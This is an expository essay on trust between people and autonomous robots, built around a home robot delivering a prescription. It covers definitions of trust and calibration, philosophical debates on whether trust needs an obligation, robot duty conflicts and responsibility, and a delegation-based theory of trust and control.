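# Trust Between Humans and Autonomous Robots: Obligation, Control and Measurement

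## What it means to trust a robot that acts for you

Researchers in philosophy, psychology, engineering and law study trust between humans and autonomous robots. An autonomous robot is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts on a task without step-by-step human direction. Examples include driverless cars, guide robots and home assistants. Researchers ask when people rely on such machines and when that reliance is justified. They also ask whether trust requires the robot, or somebody behind it, to have an obligation, and whether the power to watch and interrupt a robot replaces trust or supports it.

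Suppose a woman working a late shift asks her home robot to collect a prescription and give it to her elderly father at eight in the evening. She has delegated the errand, because she is counting on the robot's action to achieve her own goal of getting her father his medicine. She also relies on the robot, because she has stayed at work when she could have driven over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, many philosophers follow Richard Holton in holding that to rely on something is to plan on its happening, which a person can do while doubting that it will. If the shift is compulsory and no neighbour is free, she may rely on the robot despite having a low opinion of it.

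Trust is the attitude of counting on another under risk. A woman might trust a robot to make a delivery to her father but still go herself because she likes visiting him. Trustworthiness belongs to the robot and consists of the qualities that make it fitting to trust it, such as being able to read a label, hold its charge for the whole trip and tell her father from his visitor. The robot has or lacks these qualities regardless of what she believes.

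Control is her ability to find out how the errand is going and intervene in time. She has control if her phone alerts her at five past eight and a neighbour has a key, but not if the alert comes at midnight, too late for her to act. An obligation is a requirement to do something, and it may come from morality, law, a promise or a role. The pharmacist has an obligation, and so, very likely, does a company that sold the robot as a carrier of medicines. Philosophers disagree about whether the robot itself can have one, and about whether her trust depends on anyone having one.

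### How much the robot decides

At one extreme, a person drives the robot from a distance. NEO, a humanoid home robot from the company 1X, sells for about $20,000, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, as the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, reports that NEO's hands have tactile sensing and force control, but that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. If a robot like this brought the prescription, the woman would be trusting a stranger and their employer, and ordinary ideas about trust between people would cover most of the case.

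Engineers have devised scales for how much of the decision-making a machine does. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* describes a well-known one by Sheridan and Verplank, with ten levels. At the lowest level the machine does only what its operator requires, further up it offers options for a person to choose from, and at the highest it makes all the decisions.

A single scale of autonomy hides differences between robots. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers and found that 235 stated or implied a definition of robot autonomy. In 178 of those, autonomy meant the absence of a human operator while the robot runs. That definition covers a robot that wanders at random with no goal, one that reaches the pharmacy by following commands someone wrote in advance, such as one metre forward and then a left turn, and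 one that is told only to get to the pharmacy and picks its own route. Kim and colleagues think that confusion among such cases explains why one study found that more autonomy raised trust and another found that it lowered trust. The first study seems to have used "autonomy" to mean less human intervention, and the second to mean greater cognitive ability in the robot. The explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from how the two studies used the word and did not test it.

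In *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a review of 70 studies of assistive robots, Maure and Bruno (2025) count a robot as fully autonomous if it performs each action by itself, even when a person gave it the task. By that definition, the prescription robot is fully autonomous. In the vocabulary of *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*, it is self-sufficient but not self-directed, because it needs no help with the errand but did not choose it. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots in medicine, recommends stating separately who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable. For the errand, these could be the woman, the pharmacist, a remote support desk and the manufacturer, respectively.

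A washing machine also works unattended, but its owner picks a programme that fixes what it does, so she only needs to know whether the machine will run it. The robot will meet situations that no programme lists. The pharmacy may supply a generic drug in place of the brand, or the father may be asleep at eight, say he has already taken his pills, or ask for tomorrow's dose as well. Each situation calls for a choice, and a robot in perfect working order can make a harmful one. The woman is therefore relying on the robot's choices as well as its motors, and she cannot list all the right choices in advance. Trust between people has the same feature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whoever trusts must be content to leave the other some discretion. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, a 2026 interview study, notes that greater autonomy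 lets people in workplaces leave a robot alone for longer. The robot then makes more of its choices when nobody is watching.

### Two working definitions

Most empirical work on trust in robots draws on one of two definitions, neither of which was originally about robots. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is about colleagues and managers. It defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the first, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

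Trust is at its core a willingness, and a person takes on risk only by acting on it. They propose that people act when their trust exceeds the risk they see, so the same level of trust in a robot might be enough to let it handle vitamins but not heart medicine. They also insist that trust takes more than predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, and so nobody brings him any. In their account, trust is based on the other party's perceived ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person trusting) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts).

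Two clauses of the definition are hard to apply to robots. The first limits trust to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Because the definition depends on perception, a woman who regards her robot as a gadget is only taking a risk, while her neighbour, who thinks of the same model as a helper with a will of its own, may be trusting it. The second clause concerns monitoring. "Irrespective" means that the truster's willingness should not depend on control, though trust does not exclude control. Yet in their discussion of measurement, Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as a lack of risk-taking and score it in reverse. If the woman watches the robot's camera from half past seven, she shows less trusting behaviour by this measure, even if she is only curious. A separate theory addresses whether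 control competes with trust in this way.

The other definition comes from engineering. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help" a person reach his or her goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An agent may be a person or a piece of automation that acts on the world for someone, and this definition, unlike the first, does not require volition. Beliefs about the machine lead to trust, which leads to an intention and then to behaviour, but other factors can interrupt the later steps. An operator may trust a device but have no time to switch it on, or find that using it takes more effort than it is worth. Trust therefore cannot be inferred from use alone.

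Lee and See also adapt the three supports of trust between people to machines. Ability becomes performance, which is what the machine does and has done. Integrity becomes process, which is whether its way of working suits the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, which is whether people are using the machine as its designers intended. The last translation is the weakest. Lee and See acknowledge that loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people and that automation has no intentions, but they reply that a machine embodies its designers' intentions. This only partly resolves the difficulty, because Mayer and colleagues had in mind a specific attachment, and a designer can intend that patients get their medicine without any attachment to this particular father.

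Robotics has largely adopted the broader formula. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the most common definitions in the field. The formula does not include obligation. Someone who expects the robot to turn up at eight and someone who thinks its maker owes her this may both count as trusting it to the same degree. A study that uses this definition can therefore find plenty of trust in robots without settling whether trust requires an obligation.

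Those two people differ in whether their expectation is predictive or normative. A predictive expectation is a belief that something will happen. A normative expectation is the attitude that it ought to happen, so that failure counts as a fault. Lee and See quote the sociologist Bernard Barber, who wrote of expecting technically competent performance and also of expecting that others have a duty to put our interests above their own. A person can have one kind of expectation without the other, for example by thinking that a builder ought to come on Monday but not believing that he will. The difference is clearest when something goes wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a broken alarm clock disappoints its owner but does not betray her. If no medicine has come by half past eight, a woman with only a predictive expectation lowers her estimate of the robot, while one with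 a normative expectation looks for somebody to blame.

### Calibration, overtrust and undertrust

A person can trust a machine too much or too little. Lee and See use the word "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities, and undertrust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of them.

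Suppose the robot completes the errand on 90 evenings out of 100. The woman expects 99 successes, so she overtrusts it, and her brother expects 60, so he undertrusts it. Suppose also that driving over always works and counts as 5 units of trouble, while a missed dose counts as 100. Sending the robot then causes 0.10 × 100 = 10 units of trouble on average, so driving is better. The woman estimates 0.01 × 100 = 1 and sends the robot. This is misuse, or relying on a machine when its performance does not warrant it. With a less urgent medicine, where a missed dose counts as 20, sending the robot causes only 2 units on average and is the better choice. The brother estimates 0.40 × 20 = 8 and drives, which is disuse. A sister who expects exactly 90 successes drives in the first case and sends the robot in the second, though she trusts it equally in both, so refusing to rely on a robot does not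 prove undertrust.

A user's trust can also match the robot's average success rate and still be wrong on every evening. Suppose the robot succeeds on 98 per cent of ordinary evenings but only 58 per cent of those when the father has guests, and he has guests one evening in five. The average is 90 per cent, so a user who expects 90 every evening trusts the robot slightly too little on ordinary evenings and far too much when there are guests. Lee and See would say that her trust lacks temporal specificity, since it does not follow changes in the situation. They use "resolution" to mean how far trust changes when capability changes. A user whose expectation falls only from 92 to 82 per cent when guests arrive has noticed the problem but badly underrated it, because the robot's success rate falls by 40 points.

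Some definitions of overtrust consider more than a robot's performance. Aroyo and colleagues cite one by Wagner and co-workers, under which a person overtrusts a robot if she underestimates the chance of a failure, the loss it would cause, or both. A woman who correctly expects 90 successes but wrongly thinks a missed dose is harmless is well calibrated about the robot's performance, yet overtrusts it by this definition. This definition seems closer to what people worry about, though it counts a mistake about medicine as a mistake about robots.

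Household robots still often fail at ordinary chores. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that when the Californian company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, they completed the whole task in 56% of trials. A model trained without the company's data on human behaviour did so in 9%. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, all less delicate than giving a man his pills. A buyer who had seen only a successful demonstration would expect far too much, and even the 56% is an average over other people's homes, so the rate in hers may differ.

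To test whether trust is calibrated in the strict sense, a researcher has to measure trust and performance on the same scale. A questionnaire score of 5.8 out of 7 can't be converted into a number of evenings on which the robot succeeds. A researcher can use such scores to show that trust rises and falls with performance, which is useful, but not to show that trust is too high.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

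Philosophers can work out what would follow if trust required an obligation, and test the idea on cases like the alarm clock, but they cannot learn this way how many robot owners feel betrayed. Experimenters can vary one thing, such as how often the robot errs, and see what changes, but they are not allowed to put volunteers in real danger, so the stakes are usually small or staged. Surveys and field studies reach people who live and work with robots, but what people report may differ from what they do, and the studies may miss those who never bought a robot because they distrusted it from the start.

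Accident records cover people who had a great deal at stake. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Investigators can reconstruct such accidents in great detail, but the records cannot show how common overtrust is because they omit the voyages on which crews were right to rely on similar equipment. A crew's failure to check equipment also does not prove that they trusted it, since they may have been busy or checking may have been somebody else's job.

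## Philosophical arguments on whether trust requires an obligation

### Betrayal, goodwill and wills

A crew can rely on a ship's navigation system without trusting it, and many philosophers hold that nobody can trust a machine at all. They usually start from the work of Annette Baier, who held that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance, such as reliance on an alarm clock, can only be disappointed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she explained the difference by goodwill. Someone who trusts a neighbour with her keys counts on him to act out of goodwill rather than selfishness or indifferent habit, so his failure may show that he lacked goodwill, which a robot's failure from a flat battery would not.

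Richard Holton distinguishes trust from reliance by what he calls the participant stance, in which the person who trusts treats the other as a person responsible for his actions and is ready to feel betrayed by him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones's 1996 claim that "one can only trust things that have wills", since only they can have goodwill. She counts firms and government bodies as having wills, and she allows that people can trust agents "natural or artificial". Her argument excludes ordinary machinery, but it does not settle whether a robot that chooses its own route is machinery or an artificial agent.

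These views have trouble even with trust between people. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while suspecting he will abuse their trust, hoping he will grow into it. If he does abuse it, they probably feel more disappointed than betrayed. People also trust strangers without presuming goodwill, while a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Holton's stance has a similar problem. In one of Katherine Hawley's examples, a man treats his partner as a responsible person and relies on her to cook every night, but he knows she does not want dinner to become a matter of trust, and he has no reason to feel betrayed when she stops.

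Zac Cogley argues that to trust someone is partly to believe that they owe you goodwill. A trickster who relies on his victim's goodwill therefore does not trust her, because he does not believe she owes it to him. Margaret Urban Walker also ties trust to a norm, but she does not require goodwill. For her, to trust people is to expect them to act as they should, whether from kindness, pride in their role or fear of a penalty. On this view, a robot's lack of goodwill does not rule out trusting it, and the remaining question is whether there is anything a robot ought to do.

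### Commitments, obligations and functions

Hawley traces the norm to commitments. On her account, a person trusts a friend with a task if she believes he is committed to it and relies on him to do it. She distrusts him if she believes he is committed to it but does not rely on him to do it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells her example of a worker who regularly brings too much lunch and a colleague who eats the leftovers. The colleague relies on the leftovers but has no complaint on a day without any. If the two had talked about eating together that day, he could fairly expect an apology.

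Commitments in Hawley's sense can be unspoken or unwelcome, they can come with a role, and a person can trust someone to keep a promise made to somebody else. So the woman who sends her home robot with a prescription can trust the company to keep a promise it made to her father. Whether she can trust the robot depends on whether the role of carrying medicines gives it a commitment, as a pharmacist's role does. In *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, Tallant (2022) thinks objects such as windows and cars make no commitments.

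Tallant also argues that relying on someone and believing they are committed is not enough for trust. Elizabeth orders food for a work dinner, then hears from a friend that the caterers are sincere but incompetent. It is too late to make other plans, so she still relies on them. She also still believes they are committed to delivering on time, but she no longer trusts them to do it. Andrew Kirton describes a case in which someone trusts others to break a commitment. A sailor struggling in the water trusted his navy rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. He felt betrayed when the rescuers followed that duty.

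According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Nickel argued in 2007 that trusting someone to do something involves ascribing to them a moral obligation to do it. The obligation need not be real. For example, an onlooker can recognise that a bank robber trusts his driver to wait outside without agreeing that the driver has any duty to wait. Critics complain that views of this kind moralise trust too much. These views also fit robots badly, because someone who ascribes a moral obligation thinks blame would be appropriate if the other failed to meet it, and few people think a robot can deserve blame.

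Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp define trustworthiness in terms of obligations that need not be moral, so even a professional thief can be trustworthy about his contracts to steal. On their definition, as set out in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation* (Simion and Willard-Kyle, 2023), someone is maximally trustworthy with regard to an action if and only if she has a maximally strong disposition to fulfil her obligations to do it. People are more trustworthy the closer they come to this maximum, and the context determines how close they must be to count as trustworthy. For example, George skips the washing-up when the Eurovision final is on or when he has nearly finished a book, while Ann skips it only for Eurovision. Ann is the more trustworthy dishwasher, though a restaurant might not find either of them trustworthy enough.

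The definition concerns dispositions, so trustworthiness depends on more than the number of successes. Someone who misses one lunch in ten because of a sudden lockdown is as trustworthy as a friend who makes all ten. Likewise, a robot that fails to deliver because police have closed the street is as trustworthy as one whose street was open. But a robot that fails whenever a door is stiff is less trustworthy, because handling stiff doors is part of its job.

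In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) extend the definition to machines. Artifacts have functions that their designers gave them, and often functions that people kept choosing them for. These functions set norms for working properly, so a robot that stalls at the pharmacy counter fails to do what it ought to. They argue that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets these function-based obligations.

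A designer's purposes may differ from the user's. Suppose the company also designed the robot to record what is in the father's kitchen and send this to advertisers. Recording his groceries would then be one of its obligations, and the better it did this, the more trustworthy it would be in that respect. Simion and Kelp could accept this, as they accept the trustworthy thief, because they tie trustworthiness to a particular task. But the woman wants to know whether she can let the robot into her father's home, and knowing how well it spies does not help her decide. One remedy is to derive the robot's obligations from its role, so that the norms for a human courier of medicines apply to it whatever its designers intended. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, proposes instead that the technology only has to be reliable, while the people and institutions around it have to be trustworthy.

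Tallant's formula is meant to cover both people and objects. A person trusts something to act in a certain way if and only if she believes that it ought to and that it would if called upon. A friend who has promised to water the plants morally ought to water them, while a sound ladder "ought" to hold in the sense that a train ought to arrive by noon. The formula handles some awkward cases well. For example, a man who spends his money on a holiday and leaves his rickety windows in place relies on them but does not trust them, because he does not think they ought to keep a burglar out. However, the ladder's "ought" is little more than a prediction, so by this standard a woman who simply expects a robot to turn up already trusts it. Tallant's formula therefore allows for trust in machines because it does not require them to have an obligation.

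### When a norm makes trust reasonable

A driver approaching a green light trusts the drivers on the cross street to stop, though she has never met them. Simion and Willard-Kyle use such cases to argue that people often need no evidence before they trust. They propose that if an operative norm obliges someone to do something, others have a default entitlement to trust that person to do it. "Entitlement" here means that the trust is reasonable, not that anyone owes the driver anything. Contrary evidence can defeat this entitlement.

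The principle depends on people mostly complying with norms. They do so partly from habit and partly because others punish offenders, even if only by honking or acting coldly. Simion and Willard-Kyle cite the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum such as $100, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. A purely self-interested responder would accept $1. But proposers tend to offer roughly a 60/40 split, and responders often reject lopsided offers, giving up money to enforce fairness. They do this less when it costs them more. In one experiment with very high stakes, only one responder in 24 rejected the offer.

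The prescription errand involves at least three parties, and the principle works differently for each. The pharmacist is under a well-known norm to hand over the right drug, and colleagues, customers and regulators help enforce it, so the woman can trust him without looking into his career. The company is under a norm to sell only carriers that transport medicine safely. It can lose customers and its reputation, so a default entitlement to trust it also seems plausible, though weaker if its product is brand-new.

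A robot may be under a norm of proper functioning, but social disapproval cannot make it comply, and the argument that norms generally work is about people. Simion and Willard-Kyle extend their account of trustworthiness to artifacts in a note, but their case for a default entitlement to trust rests on human motives. For a washing machine, the entitlement can rest instead on the fact that manufacturers test their machines and shops stop selling unreliable ones. Home robots do not yet have such a history. A buyer who knows how often the company Figure's humanoids failed in unfamiliar homes has lost any default entitlement to trust them.

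Simion and Willard-Kyle hold that facts a person should have known can also defeat her entitlement to trust, so the woman may have lost hers even if she has never heard of those trials. Someone who has lived in Glasgow for six years should know whether its pedestrians cross wherever they like, so ignorance does not entitle that person to trust them to use the crossings. Simion and Willard-Kyle add that when lives are at stake, even a small chance of a violation affects whether acting on trust is reasonable. This applies to the woman's errand if a missed dose could kill her father.

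### Trusting the car and not its maker

Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, argues against the view that trust in a machine is really trust in the people behind it, such as a bridge's builders and the officials who maintain it. On his account, a person trusts something to perform in a certain way only if it is a salient possibility that she, or somebody she cares about, could rely on it to perform in that way. When he turns the key of his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire. Honda's employees built the car, but he does not rely on them to fire the ignition, because they don't do that, so he does not trust them to do it either. If he trusts anything to fire the ignition, it is the car.

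The argument is weaker for some robots than for cars. If a remote operator drives the robot, or can take over when it gets stuck, the company's employees may carry out part of the errand themselves, and the woman can rely on them and trust them to do that part. For a robot that works alone, Nickel's reasoning holds, but someone who agrees with Jones can accept all of it and still conclude that the woman merely relies on the robot without trusting anything.

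Nickel therefore needs to show that people do more than predict what machines will do, and he cites their anger when machines fail as evidence. Suppose an owner sends her robot to deliver something, believing only that it is likely enough to succeed to justify the risk. A failed delivery does not contradict this belief, because likely things sometimes fail to happen. She ought to lower her estimate, and she might be puzzled or curious. But people get angry at a car that will not start and at a computer that will not print the last chapter of a dissertation. Nickel distinguishes this from anger at themselves, at the manufacturer or at the way things turned out. He thinks the best explanation is that they held the machine to a standard.

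He adds that a gambler who has bet on heads has no grounds for being angry with a coin for landing tails, even with a lot of money at stake. But the gambler may reasonably be annoyed with a coin that a vending machine fails to register, because coins are supposed to work as money.

Anger is doubtful evidence, though. Nickel cites a survey of research on child development that links infants' anger to their attempts to master their physical surroundings. An infant who cannot reach a toy has no idea what toys are for, so frustration alone may be enough to make people angry. Picnickers also curse the rain without thinking that it has a function. Nickel could reply that anger at a broken printer is fitting and anger at the rain is not, as the coin example is meant to show. But he would then be judging which reactions are fitting rather than inferring an attitude from them, and Baier's followers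 will judge differently. He says he wants to show only that the attitude exists and makes sense, not that it is legitimate in the deepest sense, just as blame exists even if nobody has free will. He collected no data, and he calls for empirical work on how people come to expect things of artifacts.

Nickel calls the attitude entitlement. A car, for example, is supposed to start because that is what it is for, whether or not anyone owes this to its owner. Philosophers usually use the word in one of two other senses. The first is permission to hold a belief without proof, such as the belief that physical objects exist. If such a belief turns out to be false, there is usually nothing to be angry with. The second is a claim right. Someone who wins three apples in a bet has a claim right to them, which consists of her freedom to take them and the loser's obligation to hand them over. Nickel denies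 that an entitlement to a machine's performance must take this form.

Nickel gives three examples. A baker leaves dough overnight and counts on her own memory to come back to it. In Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, residents counted on whoever had made the call to ring again. A writer presses "save" and counts on finding the latest version in the morning. Nickel thinks that if things went wrong in these cases, irritation would be appropriate but moral blame would not, since nobody had a duty. The baker is a good example, but the other two are less convincing. A caller who leaves someone waiting by the phone has arguably wronged that person, and a company that sells a program with a "save" button seems to owe its customers a saved file.

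If Nickel is right, the woman can hold the robot to delivering the medicine without first deciding whom to sue. She might also demand compensation from the maker, and the robot's function would support her demand, but that is a separate claim and needs its own argument. Nickel's account helps her least with the decisions that most distinguish an autonomous robot from a car. A car's function is enough to establish that it should start, but the function of delivering medicine does not establish what the robot should do when the father asks for tomorrow's dose as well.

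Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) implies that all of this is reliance rather than trust. The paper responds to a European Commission expert group that had called for trustworthy AI. Ryan grants that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and make themselves vulnerable to it. But it cannot betray them, and it does not act from goodwill or a commitment to them, so he thinks they are only calculating how it will perform, which he does not count as trust. He also worries that talk of trusting the machine draws attention away from the people who built it and use it. Nickel can reply that an owner can use her entitlement as a step towards a claim on the maker. Their main disagreement is whether something that cannot answer for its failures can be subject to an "ought", which facts about robots will not settle.

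Mark Coeckelbergh starts from relationships rather than from what robots can do. He is dissatisfied with the view that separate individuals weigh the risks and then choose to trust. He thinks people often find themselves trusting because they already live among others, and that a robot can become part of that life if it appears to them as something like another person. He calls this "quasi-trust" and expects it to vary between cultures. Ryan replies that it is just misplaced trust, which can deceive people about what the machine can do. The two are partly addressing different questions. Coeckelbergh gives a plausible account of how a lonely man might come to trust a robot that chats with him, but this does not settle whether the man should trust it.

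Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting Social Robots*, argues that a social robot's façade both encourages trust and threatens to undermine it, so trust in the robot must rest on an independent judgement of the product's reliability. By this argument, the father's fondness for the robot's voice is no reason to let it handle his pills. Tavani (2015), in *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, is more willing to speak of trust in artificial agents, but distinguishes levels of trust by how autonomous the agent is, how much the person risks and whether they deal with each other directly. Even if there is a kind of trust suited to objects, a particular robot must still be worthy of it, and a robot that nobody can count on to get the right pills to the right man does not merit this trust either.

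### Knowing which duty will prevail

Suppose the father asks the robot not to tell his daughter that he skipped a pill, and the robot agrees. The next day she asks the robot whether he took it. If the robot says yes, it deceives her, and if it says no, it breaks its promise. It could decline to answer, but she would probably guess why.

Alaieri and Vellino (2016) argue in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots* that for people to trust an autonomous robot, they need to know which ethical principles it applies, and it must apply them in a deterministic and predictable way. They borrow ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including keeping promises and not deceiving, and use a promise to keep a father's secret to show how a robot's duties can conflict. They divide a robot's decision into five stages: gathering information, analysing it, generating possible actions, selecting one and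 performing it. The conflict arises at the selection stage, where a user who has read all ten rules still cannot tell what the robot will say to her, because she does not know which rule it will put first.

A maker could publish the robot's order of priorities, such as keeping confidences except when a missed dose puts someone in danger. The daughter could then trust the robot to tell her about missed heart pills, and the father would know before he spoke what it would keep private. Predictability alone would not be enough for him, because he would not confide in a robot that predictably repeated everything it heard.

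Kuipers (2018) argues in *How Can We Trust a Robot?* that a robot should follow shared norms and not just pursue the best result for whoever it serves. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and three if both testify. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves four. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so two self-interested prisoners serve three years each instead of one. Kuipers sees morality, and conventions such as driving on the right, as ways for a society to make its members trustworthy enough to cooperate. A robot that served only a daughter's interests would reveal her father's secret whenever that suited her. He would soon stop confiding in it, and she would lose the information anyway.

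Kuipers does not think that a short list of rules can capture these norms, because rules have exceptions and unintended consequences. In his design, a robot becomes trustworthy by learning from stored cases. Each case records a situation, the action taken, the resulting situation and a judgement of whether it was good or bad. In a new situation, the robot looks for similar cases and adapts what worked. It then reviews the outcome and adds a new case. Over time, it can condense clusters of similar cases into rules.

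Alaieri and Vellino attribute much of the problem to learning. They point to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, some of whom led it to make racist and sexist remarks that its programmers had not predicted. Even the developers of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go, found some of its moves hard to explain. If a robot's moral choices were equally hard to explain, people might mistake a correct decision for an unethical one and would have no grounds for trusting the robot.

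Their demand for determinism is nonetheless too strong, because people trust pharmacists even though nobody knows whether pharmacists are deterministic. It is also too weak, because a neural network that has stopped learning can give the same output every time for the same input, and its users may still have no idea what that output will be. The father and daughter need to foresee which duty the robot will act on. The robot could keep learning how to wake the father gently or where he leaves his glasses, provided that its rule about heart pills does not change.

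Alaieri and Vellino recommend something close to this, a hybrid in which firm rules prevent catastrophic failures and the robot learns within them. Kuipers also wants a hybrid, but his robot can derive new rules from its cases, so the rules may change. In both designs, a rule about danger is useful only if the robot can recognise danger, and if it learned to do that from examples, the rule is no more predictable than the recognition. Kuipers concedes that robots have difficulty learning concepts such as "self-defence" or "non-combatant". A learning robot can therefore meet the demand in part. Its priorities can be fixed and public, but its judgement of whether a case falls under them remains uncertain.

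A robot could avoid some conflicts. Kuipers notes that a good driver slows down when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may be running after it. He wants robots to learn from near misses to spot the earlier moment when a different choice would have prevented the trouble. The prescription robot could have told the father that it reports missed heart pills at the moment he asked for secrecy.

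Kuipers thinks robots will earn trust through their record of following norms. Self-driving cars that share the same ethical knowledge could earn it quickly, since the behaviour of each is evidence about all the others. But a robot that keeps learning may come to act differently from its past record. Both papers call for explanations, which help people correct the robot and predict its later behaviour but come too late to prevent the first missed dose.

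### Who could owe the delivery

When a robot acts on the wrong duty, someone may have to answer for it. Alaieri and Vellino argue that a fully predictable robot only does what its programmers made it do, so its manufacturers and users are responsible. A robot that works out its own principles from experience is more like a child growing up, and they think it should count as responsible for its actions. Combined with their view of predictability, this has the awkward implication that the better a robot can bear an obligation, the harder it is to trust. They also report the opposing argument, that responsible robots would let careless makers and malicious users shift the blame. Kuipers separates following a norm from answering for it. A robot can follow norms without being a true moral agent, and if society excludes it for bad behaviour, the exclusion will matter only to its designer, manufacturer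 or owner.

The obligation could instead fall on the robot's makers. Alaieri and Vellino cite guidelines for computing professionals under which the people who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. Those effects are harder to foresee when a robot learns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* entry describes Andreas Matthias's argument that there is a growing "responsibility gap", because the less people can directly control what a machine does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. The gap is narrower than this argument suggests, at least for makers. A company may be unable to foresee when a particular robot will hand over a double dose, but it can foresee that some of its robots will make mistakes with medicines, and it chose to sell the robots.

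Nickel thinks makers also have a duty to give sound evidence that their product deserves trust, rather than just persuade people by whatever works. Users do not need to follow probability calculations to understand such evidence. They can understand that the maker will suffer if the product fails, or that an independent body has staked its reputation on it. He also thinks such evidence makes trust more stable. Someone who trusts a website with her private details only because her friends have had no problems may stop using it after one bad story, even if the friend who tells it caused the problem herself. If she knows that an independent body checks the site's privacy, she has a reason to reconsider before giving up on the site.

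Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, compare computers to lawyers, stockbrokers and performers' managers, who pursue a client's interests within a role that has standards of diligence and authority. The prescription robot also acts for someone else, the daughter. Diligence would require it to check the name on the label, and the limits of its authority would determine whether it may accept a generic drug in place of the brand. Both human agents and computers need accurate information, but a human agent often has a responsibility to gather and update it, while a computer depends on its program and on what its user has told it. If the daughter forgets to mention a new allergy, part of the fault is therefore hers.

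The comparison shows what the robot ought to do more clearly than it shows who bears the obligation. A client can sue a careless lawyer, but a robot has no money or licence to lose, and Johnson and Powers leave open what form accountability should take for computer agents and their designers. Tollon accepts that artificial systems can act for others in this way but has reservations about calling them autonomous agents, because autonomy has traditionally been a basis for responsibility in moral philosophy, while engineers mean only that a system runs without much human control.

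*Trusting the (ro)botic other* (de Laat, 2016) argues that people who meet robots in a hospital, shop or bank can draw on their trust in the institution. They assume that it tested the machines privately before deploying them in public. De Laat calls such places "zones of trust", though strictly speaking people there are relying on the institution's overall accountability. He also describes teams of robots and human operators in which the operators deal with the outside world. Trust within the team is still based on prediction, but outsiders can have normative expectations of the team because it includes people. If a pharmacy ran its own delivery robots and had a pharmacist on the phone, a customer would have someone to hold responsible for the delivery. A family that buys its own robot has no such person unless the manufacturer provides one.

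## How control replaces, completes or raises trust

A family with no pharmacist on the phone can still watch its robot and step in when something goes wrong. Watching might show that the family does not trust the robot, or it might let them trust it with the errand. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, researchers at Italy's National Research Council, developed a theory in which both can be true. They treat trust as the mental side of delegation, so they ask what a person must believe before handing over a task.

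### The beliefs behind delegation

*Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) lists the beliefs that make up trust. The woman who sends her home robot with her father's prescription must believe that it can do the errand (competence) and that it will (disposition). She must also believe that she needs the robot, or is at least better off using it (dependence), and that her father will get his medicine as a result (fulfilment). If she sends a person instead, she must also believe that he intends to go, will not change his mind on the way and is confident that he can do it. A person who lacks confidence may be hard to trust, but confidence is a poor reason to trust a robot, because one that phones her when it cannot read a label is safer than one that guesses.

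On this account, only something with goals and beliefs can trust, but the thing it trusts may have neither. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises the levels of delegation as running from mere reliance to cases where the other party agrees to take on the concern. A man who relies on a colleague's leftovers for lunch is at the lowest level, and someone whose courier has accepted an order is at the highest.

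Promises, contracts and norms matter in this theory because they change what people believe about each other. If the woman learns that the robot's maker has signed a service contract, she may think a delivery more likely because she knows how contracts affect companies. Katherine Hawley treats commitment as part of trust itself, while Castelfranchi and Falcone treat it as one of several reasons to expect someone to act, along with his training, his character and his friendship with the person who trusts him.

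The economist Oliver Williamson argued that, at least in commerce, talk of trust adds nothing to a calculation of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone reply with the case of an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from school. The father asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, not about the probability of an assault, because he needs something to base an estimate on. They still quantify trust, defining the degree of trust as the product of the credibilities that the other party has the opportunity to do the task, has the ability to do it, and will do it.

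Suppose the woman is sure that the robot will try, and she puts its ability at 0.9 and the chance of a clear route at 0.8. The product is 0.72. It would also be 0.72 if the two estimates were swapped, so she cannot tell from the product alone which problem to address. If the route is the weaker factor, she might ask the neighbours to keep their bicycles out of the stairwell. If the robot's ability is the weaker factor, she might ask the pharmacist for a box that it can grip.

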